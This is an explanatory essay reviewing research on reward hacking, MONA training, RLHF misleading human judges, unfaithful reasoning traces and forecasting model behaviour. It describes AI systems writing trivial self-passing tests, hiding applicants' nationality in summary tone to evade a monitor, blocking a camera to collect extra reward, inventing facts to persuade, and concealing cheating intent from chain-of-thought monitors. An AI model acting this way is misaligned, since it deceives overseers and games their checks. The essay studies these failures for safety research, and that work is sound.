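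Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware, while its developers scan outgoing code for malware. Ordinary training against the scanner might teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compression would earn no extra reward, even if the overseer didn't know it could fool a scanner, because the overseer has no reason to prefer compressed code.

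The team also proves that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has no incentive to influence any state or reward after the current step. It does have an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a human rater believe the action will turn out well.

### Writing easy tests and passing them

In the coding experiment, a language model receives a short programming problem and first writes ten tests. An AI judge scores whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the whole problem. The model then writes a program and earns a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for length.

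One task was to write a program that sorts a list of numbers. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the agent wrote the same test ten times, checking that the program returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 when given 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The tests were correct, and its program passed them all by returning whatever list it received. That program was also eight characters shorter than one that sorts, which reduced its length penalty by 0.016. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

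The judge's score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose the agent's programs typically pass 60% of thorough tests and 100% of easy ones, and the judge gives both sets of tests full marks. If we ignore length, ordinary training gives thorough tests a reward of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and easy ones 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so it reinforces the easy tests. MONA gives the test-writing step a reward of 0.1 in both cases, so it favors neither.

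That tie means MONA did not reward thorough tests either. The agent probably kept writing varied tests because it had done so from the start. Easy tests are also less likely to contain mistakes, so the judge may have slightly favoured them. If so, much longer training might have produced them under MONA too. However, Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both agents tried the hack during training, and only ordinary training reinforced it.

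The researchers had also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. Without that instruction, it would have solved the problems too well at the start for training to improve it much. The researchers accept that the instruction may have affected what the agents learned.

### Hidden nationality and a blocked camera

In another experiment, the model reviews invented loan applications. It first writes a summary that should leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application based on the summary alone. A monitor penalises any hint of nationality. The researchers rigged the data so that the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Accepting everyone whose income exceeds their expenses matches the rewarded decision only 70% of the time. Each match earns 1 and each mismatch loses 1, so an agent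 that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Ordinary training raised the average above 0.4 with almost no penalties, because the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries without stating it. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was Welsh, but "very little disposable income" when she was English and otherwise identical. The monitor did not cause this concealment, since the agent still hid nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it. This was probably because the original model already tended not to mention nationality.

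The last experiment uses a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect two rewards.

| | Coding | Loans | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Calculated best moves; also a small neural network |
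| Measured reward | Passing its own tests | Matching the biased decisions | 1 for each box |
| True goal | Passing independent tests | Deciding without using nationality | 1 for the first box, −1 for each extra one |
| Result of ordinary training | High measured reward, poor programs | Above 0.4, using nationality | Blocks the camera: measured 2, true 0 |
| Result of MONA | Lower measured reward, better programs | About 0.4, not using nationality | Pushes in one box: measured 1, true 1 |

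The camera scores exclude a small penalty for each move. In all three experiments, developers who compared only the measured rewards would have chosen the system that cheated.

Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train a network that already blocked the camera every time. The network unlearned the habit in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the task. This suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces, not just which strategies an agent happens to try.

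The experiments show that MONA leads to fewer unapproved plans in training, but they don't directly measure behaviour under distribution shift. The independent coding tests check programs more thoroughly, but the problems come from the same collection. The researchers came closest to testing a shift when they changed only the nationality of each loan applicant. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. A bank whose applicants no longer fitted the old pattern would presumably see the same difference. But the researchers chose this change because they already knew which shortcut to look for.

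MONA would probably not have helped in CoinRun, where an overseer would have had no single move to object to.

### Inaccurate approval and approval based on results

In the camera experiment, the researchers calculated approval from a player that always behaved as they intended, then added random errors. As the errors grew, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task properly less consistently. Even with large errors, an agent could do well without cheating if it looked the right number of steps ahead. Agents given no approval had to look further ahead to learn the task, but they cheated less than agents given very inaccurate approval.

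Random errors are a mild test because they are as likely to count against a hack as in its favour. The doctors who approved heart-rhythm drugs shared a mistaken belief, and a shared mistake can consistently favour a bad plan.

The hacking returned when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen model (no longer learning) make a decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the tone swayed the frozen model's decisions. This happened even though the agent was still trained to look only one step ahead, so MONA depends on approval given before results are known as well as on one-step training.

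Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of giving approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest method, overseers approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers will often do better to predict how useful a step will be if the agent carries on, because people can recognise a good plan more easily than invent one.

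Better predictions can make approval less safe. Suppose the overseer relies on a prediction market, in which traders bet on the reward. A trader might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why the trader expected it to succeed.

### A reproduction with learned approval

In practice, developers would often have to use a model that predicts an overseer's approval. Heath, an independent researcher, tried this with the camera task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026). Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data the DeepMind team had released, without repeating the full training. Heath then trained two simple classifiers, one to estimate the chance of the intended behaviour and the other the chance of the hack, and used the difference between the two estimates as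 the approval signal.

| | Ordinary training (released data) | MONA with exact approval (released data) | MONA with the best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked the reward | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never cheated, but it apparently failed at the task about 88% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The new training runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. Longer training might produce an agent that does the task properly or one that blocks the camera.

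The learned approval also came from classifiers trained to recognise this particular hack, so even a competent agent that never cheated would have provided little evidence about hacks its overseer had never seen. The original experiments are better evidence on that point, because the judge that scored the coding tests was not checking for easy tests.

### Limits and costs

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the coding task, the agent could write a program that recognises the inputs in its own tests and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step small enough for overseers to judge accurately. Each step must also be too small to do unacceptable harm on its own, which may be hard to ensure with a very capable system.

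Multi-step hacks can also arise by luck. If a step that sets up a hack looks useful for some other reason, the overseer will approve it, and the agent can then exploit the new situation. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such plans, but because it can happen, they can't prove that MONA rules out multi-step hacks. They also warn that a model might pursue hacks because of a character it learned elsewhere, even if MONA training gives it no incentive to.

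MONA also discourages good plans that overseers don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but proved brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low rating. In Go the reward is exactly what people want, so a strange move that wins is a good move. But when the reward is imperfect, a strange plan with a high score could be a discovery or a hack, and overseers may not be able to tell which.

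MONA allows a system to do more than imitate its overseers. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over after it. A system that chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval then does at least as well as the expert, because the expert's own action is always one of the options.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. In 2025, they judged that these systems could do only limited harm, and that developers should first try to detect and correct reward hacking. They make an exception for important safety properties where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitors to catch them all. They argue that detection may stop working for more capable systems, because training against a monitor can teach a system to evade it.

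### Training for approval

The main objection to MONA is that a system may learn to game approval, just as Ought warned it would game an outcome measure. In the earlier example with 1,000 methods, training for approval made review almost worthless.

The best-known human study of this problem concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People judge a chatbot's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot is trained to earn high scores from it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes models more accurate or only more convincing. They used two models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

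The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the answers about stories and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, earned more for correct judgements, and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. Two versions of the story experiment used different reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

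| After RLHF | Stories, specific reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of all judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The story model learned to invent more convincing evidence and make more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test the judges thought of. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often.

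These results are disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the story model had seen only the beginning of each story during training. By their estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models hadn't seen the stories at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. Wen's team defended this as part of the design, because the people in an earlier study hadn't seen the full stories either, but those people had other help in judging the arguments.

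Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy was close to chance, but the hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains much of the lost accuracy, but it can't be the only cause of the hacking.

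They reran only one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They agree that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but question how often standard RLHF has this effect. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models' errors were harder for people to spot, but their set-up probably exaggerated the problem. The rerun suggests that training for approval can make a model more truthful if the overseer has the information needed to check its answers.

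In a newer study, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three messages to persuade another model that the defendant was guilty. Training rewarded the prosecutor for raising the other model's stated probability of a conviction.

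With a sceptical listener, who began at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller prosecutor and from 37 to 86 for the larger one. The number of invented facts grew from about one per case to more than six. Unlike the MONA experiments, this one also measured behaviour in new conditions. The prosecutors invented more facts when they later had to sell a house or give nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do. For the larger model, the number more than doubled.

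Honest techniques such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion. The best compromise combined guidance on acceptable techniques, a few clean examples and penalties for dishonest techniques. The listener was an AI model that reported a belief rather than approving a method, and the same kind of model counted the invented facts, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about human approval.

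### Does it help to approve before results?

Defenders of MONA can reply that approval is harder to exploit if overseers give it before seeing results and agents are trained to look only one step ahead. Experiments support both conditions. In the loan experiment, hacking returned when approval depended on a later decision. In the camera experiment, agents that looked further ahead were more likely to block the camera.

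But the training that Wen and colleagues studied already met both conditions. Each answer or program was a single step, rewarded before anyone saw what it led to, so MONA would have changed very little. If their results with human evaluators hold up even in part, approving in advance and looking only one step ahead don't stop a model from learning to make a bad answer look good.

MONA would have made more difference in the courtroom. The prosecutors were rewarded for an outcome, the listener's final belief. A MONA overseer would instead judge each message before the listener replied, so changing the listener's belief would not be rewarded by itself. Invented facts would still be rewarded if they impressed the overseer, but an overseer who compared each message with the list of evidence could reject many of them. Wei and colleagues found that as training went on, the fabrications became easier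 for a given version of the model to recognise, but the prosecutors themselves became worse at recognising them. Developers would therefore be unwise to use the model being trained as its own overseer.

MONA is therefore most useful against unforeseen plans that look pointless to the overseer, such as compressing a file to get it past a scanner. It does little against an invented statistic that makes an argument look stronger, unless the overseer has the time and information to check it.

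## Can people forecast what a system they understand will do?

An overseer who approves a plan is also predicting where it will lead, and researchers can measure how accurate those predictions are. People who can see a small model's arithmetic predict its output better than people who can't, but in most tests they were worse at correcting its serious mistakes. Explanations of opaque models have rarely made a clear difference. Language models add another difficulty, because the reasoning people read may not be what produced the answer. In one recent study, a simulator fitted to past training runs forecast misbehaviour fairly well without any information about the network's internal workings.

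### Simulation tests

A simulation test measures forecast error directly by having people study a model and then predict its output in cases they haven't seen. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses two versions. In forward simulation, people see a new input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output for it, then predict the output for an altered version of the input.

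Tests of how well people can predict a model's outputs are easy to get wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the subject but nothing about the model can predict 90% of its outputs just by giving the right answers. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. They also tested people on examples other than the ones explained, since an explanation often gives away the output. They measured how well people predicted after seeing the same examples without explanations, so that they could attribute any improvement to the explanations.

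### Apartments with too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that adds up weighted features. Only some participants could see the weights. In most of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. All versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

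In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 new apartments, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the model with two weights guessed its predictions best. That model is easy to work out: $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, with a fixed adjustment. People who saw all eight weights guessed worse than any other group, including those who saw no weights, even though anyone with a calculator could have worked through the eight-feature formula.

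The model had an obvious fault. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It would price a 350-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms about $262,000 higher than an ordinary 788-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and one bathroom. The researchers used apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether people would correct the model.

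| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw the weights correct the model less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the layout was unusual | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

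Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the strange layout. People who couldn't see the weights seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so their guess of its prediction was too low. That guess was still on the screen when they estimated the price themselves, and it may have kept their estimate closer to a sensible one. Forecasting a model well is therefore a different skill from knowing when to overrule it.

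Seeing the model's weights helped the researchers design the odd apartments, because they could tell that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The researchers were looking for failures, while the participants were trying to price apartments. Someone who reviews a method before approving it is more like the researchers, so the experiments may understate what a careful reviewer could find. The participants were also laypeople, and professionals might have done better.

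### Explaining a black box

Many models are too large for anyone to work through their arithmetic, so researchers try to explain individual outputs instead. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on neural networks that either judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

LIME, a widely used method, gives weights to a few features to approximate how the network behaves near one input. An anchor is a rule that makes the output very likely, such as the presence of a particular word. A prototype is the most similar example in the network's training data. A decision-boundary explanation shows a series of edits that would change the output. The fifth kind combines the other four.

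Hase and Bansal recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and analysed 2,166 of their predictions. Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 63% of outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed once they had explanations.

| Explanation | Reviews | Incomes | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
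|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The first two columns group the predictions by subject, and the last two group the same predictions by type of test. Only LIME's gain on incomes and the prototype's gain on counterfactual tests were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one such result, so these gains are uncertain. But most estimates could be off by around ten points, so the study could easily have missed a useful explanation.

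The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. If that holds more generally, reviewers can't rely on their sense that they understand a method, and someone has to test their predictions.

An accurate explanation of one case may not help people predict the next. In one example, the network had classified a review as positive, and the anchor explanation was the single word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the output for a version that replaced this word and some others. The rule didn't apply to the new version because the word was gone. After seeing explanations of various kinds, the students gave only 7 correct answers out of 13.

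Researchers can also run simulation tests with a language model in place of the human forecaster. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanations. For instance, a capable simulator might predict an answer by solving the problem itself, and its success would then be weak evidence that the explanation would help a person. The paper also cites 2025 work by Limpijankit and colleagues, who found that explanations helped more on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones.

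### What people expect of language models

Most people who use a language model can't explain how it works, and judge what it can do from the answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make that judgement. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

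For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. A small language model trained on the survey could predict fairly well when it would. Given one case where people had revised their estimate and one where they hadn't, it identified the revised one 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a formula based only on whether the earlier answer was right. People therefore generalize from answers in consistent ways, but a model's actual abilities may not follow the same pattern.

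When people wrongly predict what a model can do, a more capable model can give them worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who knows the first model's limits relies on it for 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The same user sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, assumes it can do the easier kinds of math too, and relies on it for 100 questions of each of the three kinds, getting 100 wrong answers out of 300.

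Vafa and colleagues used their model of human judgement to test eight language models. For each question, they calculated

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the language model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is the probability that people would give it of being right, and α sets how much a wrong answer matters. They then scaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. With α = 1, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With α = 99, which describes a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

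The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and the scores came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. It is more striking that all the scores are low. When α is that large, a model's score is close to the average of 1 − b over the questions it gets wrong, so people would have given each of the eight models roughly a 60% chance of answering correctly on questions it went on to get wrong.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined where 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 made errors on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting text. One group of people judged how hard the questions were, and another checked the models' answers.

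Models made more errors on questions that people considered harder, so human expectations were somewhat useful. But the models also made mistakes on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty, and every LLaMA model answered fewer than 60% of the easiest questions correctly. A user who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers will not expect it to fail at "Add 3913 and 92".

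Early models often gave no usable answer, so the user could see that they had failed. Later models more often gave plausible wrong answers, which the people checking them frequently accepted. Zhou and colleagues found that both the models' errors and the checkers' mistakes were rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to verify.

These studies tested far weaker models than today's, and Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning. More recent work suggests that models and people still struggle with different problems. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) finds that, for mathematics and programming problems, a model's internal activity before it starts answering contains an estimate of whether it will succeed, which a simple linear formula can extract. That estimate differs systematically from human judgements of difficulty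 and changes with the settings used to generate the answer.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' performance varied greatly, even between tasks based on the same dataset. General expertise in a subject didn't explain the variation. Someone who has seen a model predict one outcome well can't assume that it will predict another well from the same records. The paper tested the models' abilities, so it doesn't show whether today's users make larger or smaller forecast errors than people did in 2024.

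### When the written reasoning is not the method

A language model's reasoning trace may not help people forecast what the model will do. The trace appears to set out the model's method, but the maze experiments with swapped records gave reason to doubt that models use the methods they write down.

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning trace is faithful by asking the model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace would mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Newer models may differ.

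Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained small models on maths problems by rewarding them for correct answers. The prompt included the answer, disguised as the problem's ID number, and the models learned to copy it.

In one example, the model had to count the ways of arranging seven books on a shelf under certain rules. It wrote a sensible plan, then reached the correct answer, 48, through the false equation 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The left side equals 96. A careful reader would catch the error, but a hurried one might not.

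Wang and colleagues designed a test that doesn't depend on what the trace claims. They cut the trace short at various points, make the model answer immediately, and record how much reward the answer earns on average. A model that is copying the answer needs little of its written reasoning, so it earns a high reward early. The area under the curve of reward against trace length measures this. With invented rewards, the calculation looks like this:

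| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that needs its reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Model that copies the answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

The researchers treat a response as cheating if its area is larger than the average for the model before training. They compared this method with an AI monitor that read the whole trace, using a score that equals 1 when a detector catches every cheating response and flags no others. In one set of tests on a small model, their method scored nearly 1 in mathematics, while the monitor levelled off at about 0.7. In programming, their method scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1, even though the prompt had instructed the model to disclose any use of the hint.

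The method works only when cheating takes less effort than solving the problem, and the researchers had planted the shortcuts themselves. More encouragingly, models trained without the shortcut needed most of the reasoning in their traces to earn the reward.

The difference matters most in new cases. Suppose a reviewer approves the plan in the bookshelf trace and expects the model to solve 90% of similar problems. If the new problems have ordinary ID numbers, a model that copies the ID will get nearly all of them wrong. Wang and colleagues confirmed that their model failed when they removed the hint or replaced it with a wrong one. The reviewer approved a method that the model wasn't using, so the approval doesn't help predict what the model will do. If the sensible plan made the reviewer more confident, the forecast may be worse than it would have been without the trace. Someone who knew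 about the ID numbers could have predicted the failure without reading any traces.

Training can make this problem worse. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model penalised for revealing in its reasoning trace that it intended to cheat could learn to hide the intention and keep cheating. Rewarding approved traces could have a similar effect.

### Forecasting from past training runs

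People can also forecast a system's behaviour from records of how similar systems behaved, without understanding its method. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) do this for reward hacking in programming tasks in *SimHack*. Depending on the version of the task, their models could cheat either by writing their own easy tests or by returning the expected answers to the examples in the prompt. The researchers wanted to predict the onset of reward hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts are hacks.

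The experiments covered 325 training runs of models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The rate of hacking before training poorly predicted the onset of hacking during training, and a model that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach it. The onset also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts at each problem, and it varied between runs with the same settings.

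Training can't reinforce a hack until the model tries it, so luck and the number of attempts affect whether the hack is reinforced. If a model hacks a certain problem 2% of the time, the chance of at least one hack is about 28% in 16 attempts and 73% in 64.

How strongly training then reinforces the hack depends on the rewards of the other attempts at the same problem. In the type of reinforcement learning Deng and colleagues used, each attempt's weight is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. If one hack is the only success in 16 attempts, its weight is about 3.9. If ten honest solutions also succeed, its weight is about 0.7. This may be why hacking became dominant sooner when training moved from easy problems to hard ones, where honest solutions were too rare to lower the hack's weight much.

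SimHack, their simulator, tracks the probabilities that an attempt at each problem will be correct, a hack or something else, without modeling the network's internal workings. At each simulated step, it draws random attempts from these probabilities, then updates them using effects learned from real training runs. Rewarding a hack on one problem can raise the chance of hacking on others. The researchers repeat the simulation to get a range of likely onset times.

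In the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset for the larger one under eight training set-ups. They compared these predictions with forecasts based on five real runs of each set-up, and scored both against five further runs.

| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss when predicting the step by which a fifth of runs reach the onset | 0.079 | 0.083 |
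| Correlation between predicted and actual order of the set-ups | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Real runs varied so much that the median of five was a mediocre predictor of the next five. Both methods had zero error in one set-up, probably because hacking never took over before training ended. Excluding that set-up, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose four orderings of the problems, which delayed the onset in real training by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. The ten small runs that SimHack learned from took about 133 hours of processor time, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. SimHack therefore takes less processor time than real runs once developers compare more than a few set-ups.

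This is good evidence that people can forecast some behaviour without understanding a model's method. But the researchers relied on their understanding of the training procedure, since they built how it weights rewards into the simulator. The new set-ups also used problems from the same pool as the runs SimHack had learned from, and in the main test they had the same loophole. SimHack needs earlier runs in which hacking occurred and a detector that recognises it, so it can't forecast a kind of hack that nobody has recorded. The researchers who studied apartment prices didn't need such a record to find their model's fault, because they could see it in the weights.

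## What experiment could settle the question?

None of the comparisons so far changed only whether people endorsed a method. Prospect theory was also simpler than the random forest, step labels carried more information than answer labels, and Anthropic's refusals with more ethical reasoning may have been better in other ways. A decisive study would train many systems on one task, keep those that do equally well, and then change one thing at a time. Researchers have already tried most parts of this design separately.

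### Many systems with the same score

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, come closest to the starting point. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training strings perfectly: accept equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or accept only properly nested brackets. Shortened examples show where the rules differ:

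| String | Used in | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-bracket rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Training | Accept | Accept | Accept |
|) | Training | Reject | Reject | Accept |
|)( | Test | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| )( | Test | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Every network got at least 99% of familiar strings right. On the new strings, some networks counted brackets and others followed the nesting rule, as the researchers expected. A small third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. That rule wrongly accepts half of the training strings that a network should reject, so these networks must have used it only on unfamiliar strings.

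The larger study needs a task on which people have opinions, because nobody approves or disapproves of a rule about brackets. It could use a simulated emergency department in which each system chooses the next patient to treat and the simulator counts the harm caused by waiting. The researchers would keep only systems whose scores on ordinary days are within a percentage point of each other. They should confirm the match on fresh cases, because systems that qualified by luck will tend to score lower the second time.

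Each training set-up also needs many runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models trained on 13 datasets but uses one seed for each combination, so its results can't show how much a second run would differ from the first.

If endorsed methods usually score lower in ordinary conditions, matching will select unusual ones, and the study won't show whether endorsement is worth a lower score.

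### Explanation, approval and training pressure

Emergency doctors would review each system's past decisions, and a randomly chosen half of the doctors would also read an accurate explanation of the system's rule. Because both halves judge the same system, any difference between their forecasts should come from the explanation. A few doctors should get a plausible explanation of a different system's rule, to show how easily a convincing explanation can lead doctors to approve a system.

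Researchers can find out which known rule a system follows by testing it on constructed patient cases for which the rules give different answers. But the first-bracket networks show that a system may follow a rule nobody thought to include.

Explaining a system doesn't change how well it works, so to find out whether endorsement improves performance, the researchers have to use endorsement to choose which systems to keep. From each batch of equally successful systems, they could keep one that the doctors approve, one that the doctors reject and one drawn at random. They would do this with and without explanations, to separate the effect of approval from that of understanding.

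The pressure to win approval during training is easier to control. Researchers would randomly assign training runs to receive no reward for approval, a small one or a large one. Doctors who took no part in the training would review the results. The important comparison is between systems with the same score and the same approval but different rewards for approval in training. If those trained with a large reward do worse in new conditions, their approval is weaker evidence of how well they generalize.

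### Simplicity and causes

Researchers have no agreed measure of simplicity. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which people usually expect to favour simple rules. In the bracket networks, this penalty made counting more common with one or three layers and nesting more common with two. Li and colleagues conclude that the simplest rule depends on the set-up. The study should therefore specify several measures in advance, such as the length of the shortest known program that reproduces a system's decisions and the number of examples a new network needs to learn them.

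The researchers can also build the task so that approval and simplicity vary independently. "Treat the sickest patient first" is a short rule that doctors would probably approve. "Treat the patient nearest the door" is just as short and works equally well as long as nurses put the sickest patients there. The comparison would also need longer versions of both rules.

Separating approval from knowledge of causes takes more planning, because doctors will tend to approve rules that rely on causes. In a simulator, researchers decide what causes what, so they can include a real cause of harm that doctors don't believe in and a warning sign that doctors wrongly trust, as cardiologists once trusted extra heartbeats. Doctors will then reject some systems that rely on real causes and approve some that don't.

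### Hidden shifts

Researchers who choose the new conditions themselves may, even unintentionally, choose ones that suit their view. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition that avoided this. The organisers defined a 14-dimensional space of choices between gambles, and an algorithm drew the problems from it at random. Teams had to submit working code, and the organisers did not publish the 60 test problems until a day after the deadline.

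The winning entry combined machine learning with behavioural theory. An entry with no machine learning came a close second, and the only entry with no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20. The competition was a well-run blind test, but the entries differed in much more than their use of theory. The test problems also came from the same space as the training problems, so hiding them did not produce a distribution shift.

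An outside team could create distribution shifts from existing data. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a paper on trajectory prediction, describes each scenario by some feature, trains models on one part of that feature's range and tests them on the rest. The data format and quality stay the same, so only the chosen feature changes.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can change for a system that acts. The hospital examples here are invented.

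| What changes | Example in the emergency department |
|---|---|
| Starting situation | The waiting room is already full |
| What the system observes | A blood pressure monitor reads too low |
| How people or machines carry out its choices | Nurses act on them half an hour late |
| How the situation develops | A new infection worsens faster |
| What counts as success | The hospital starts to penalise long waits |

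Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of learning methods depended on what changed. None of the studies they selected tested a change in what the system observes or how its choices take effect.

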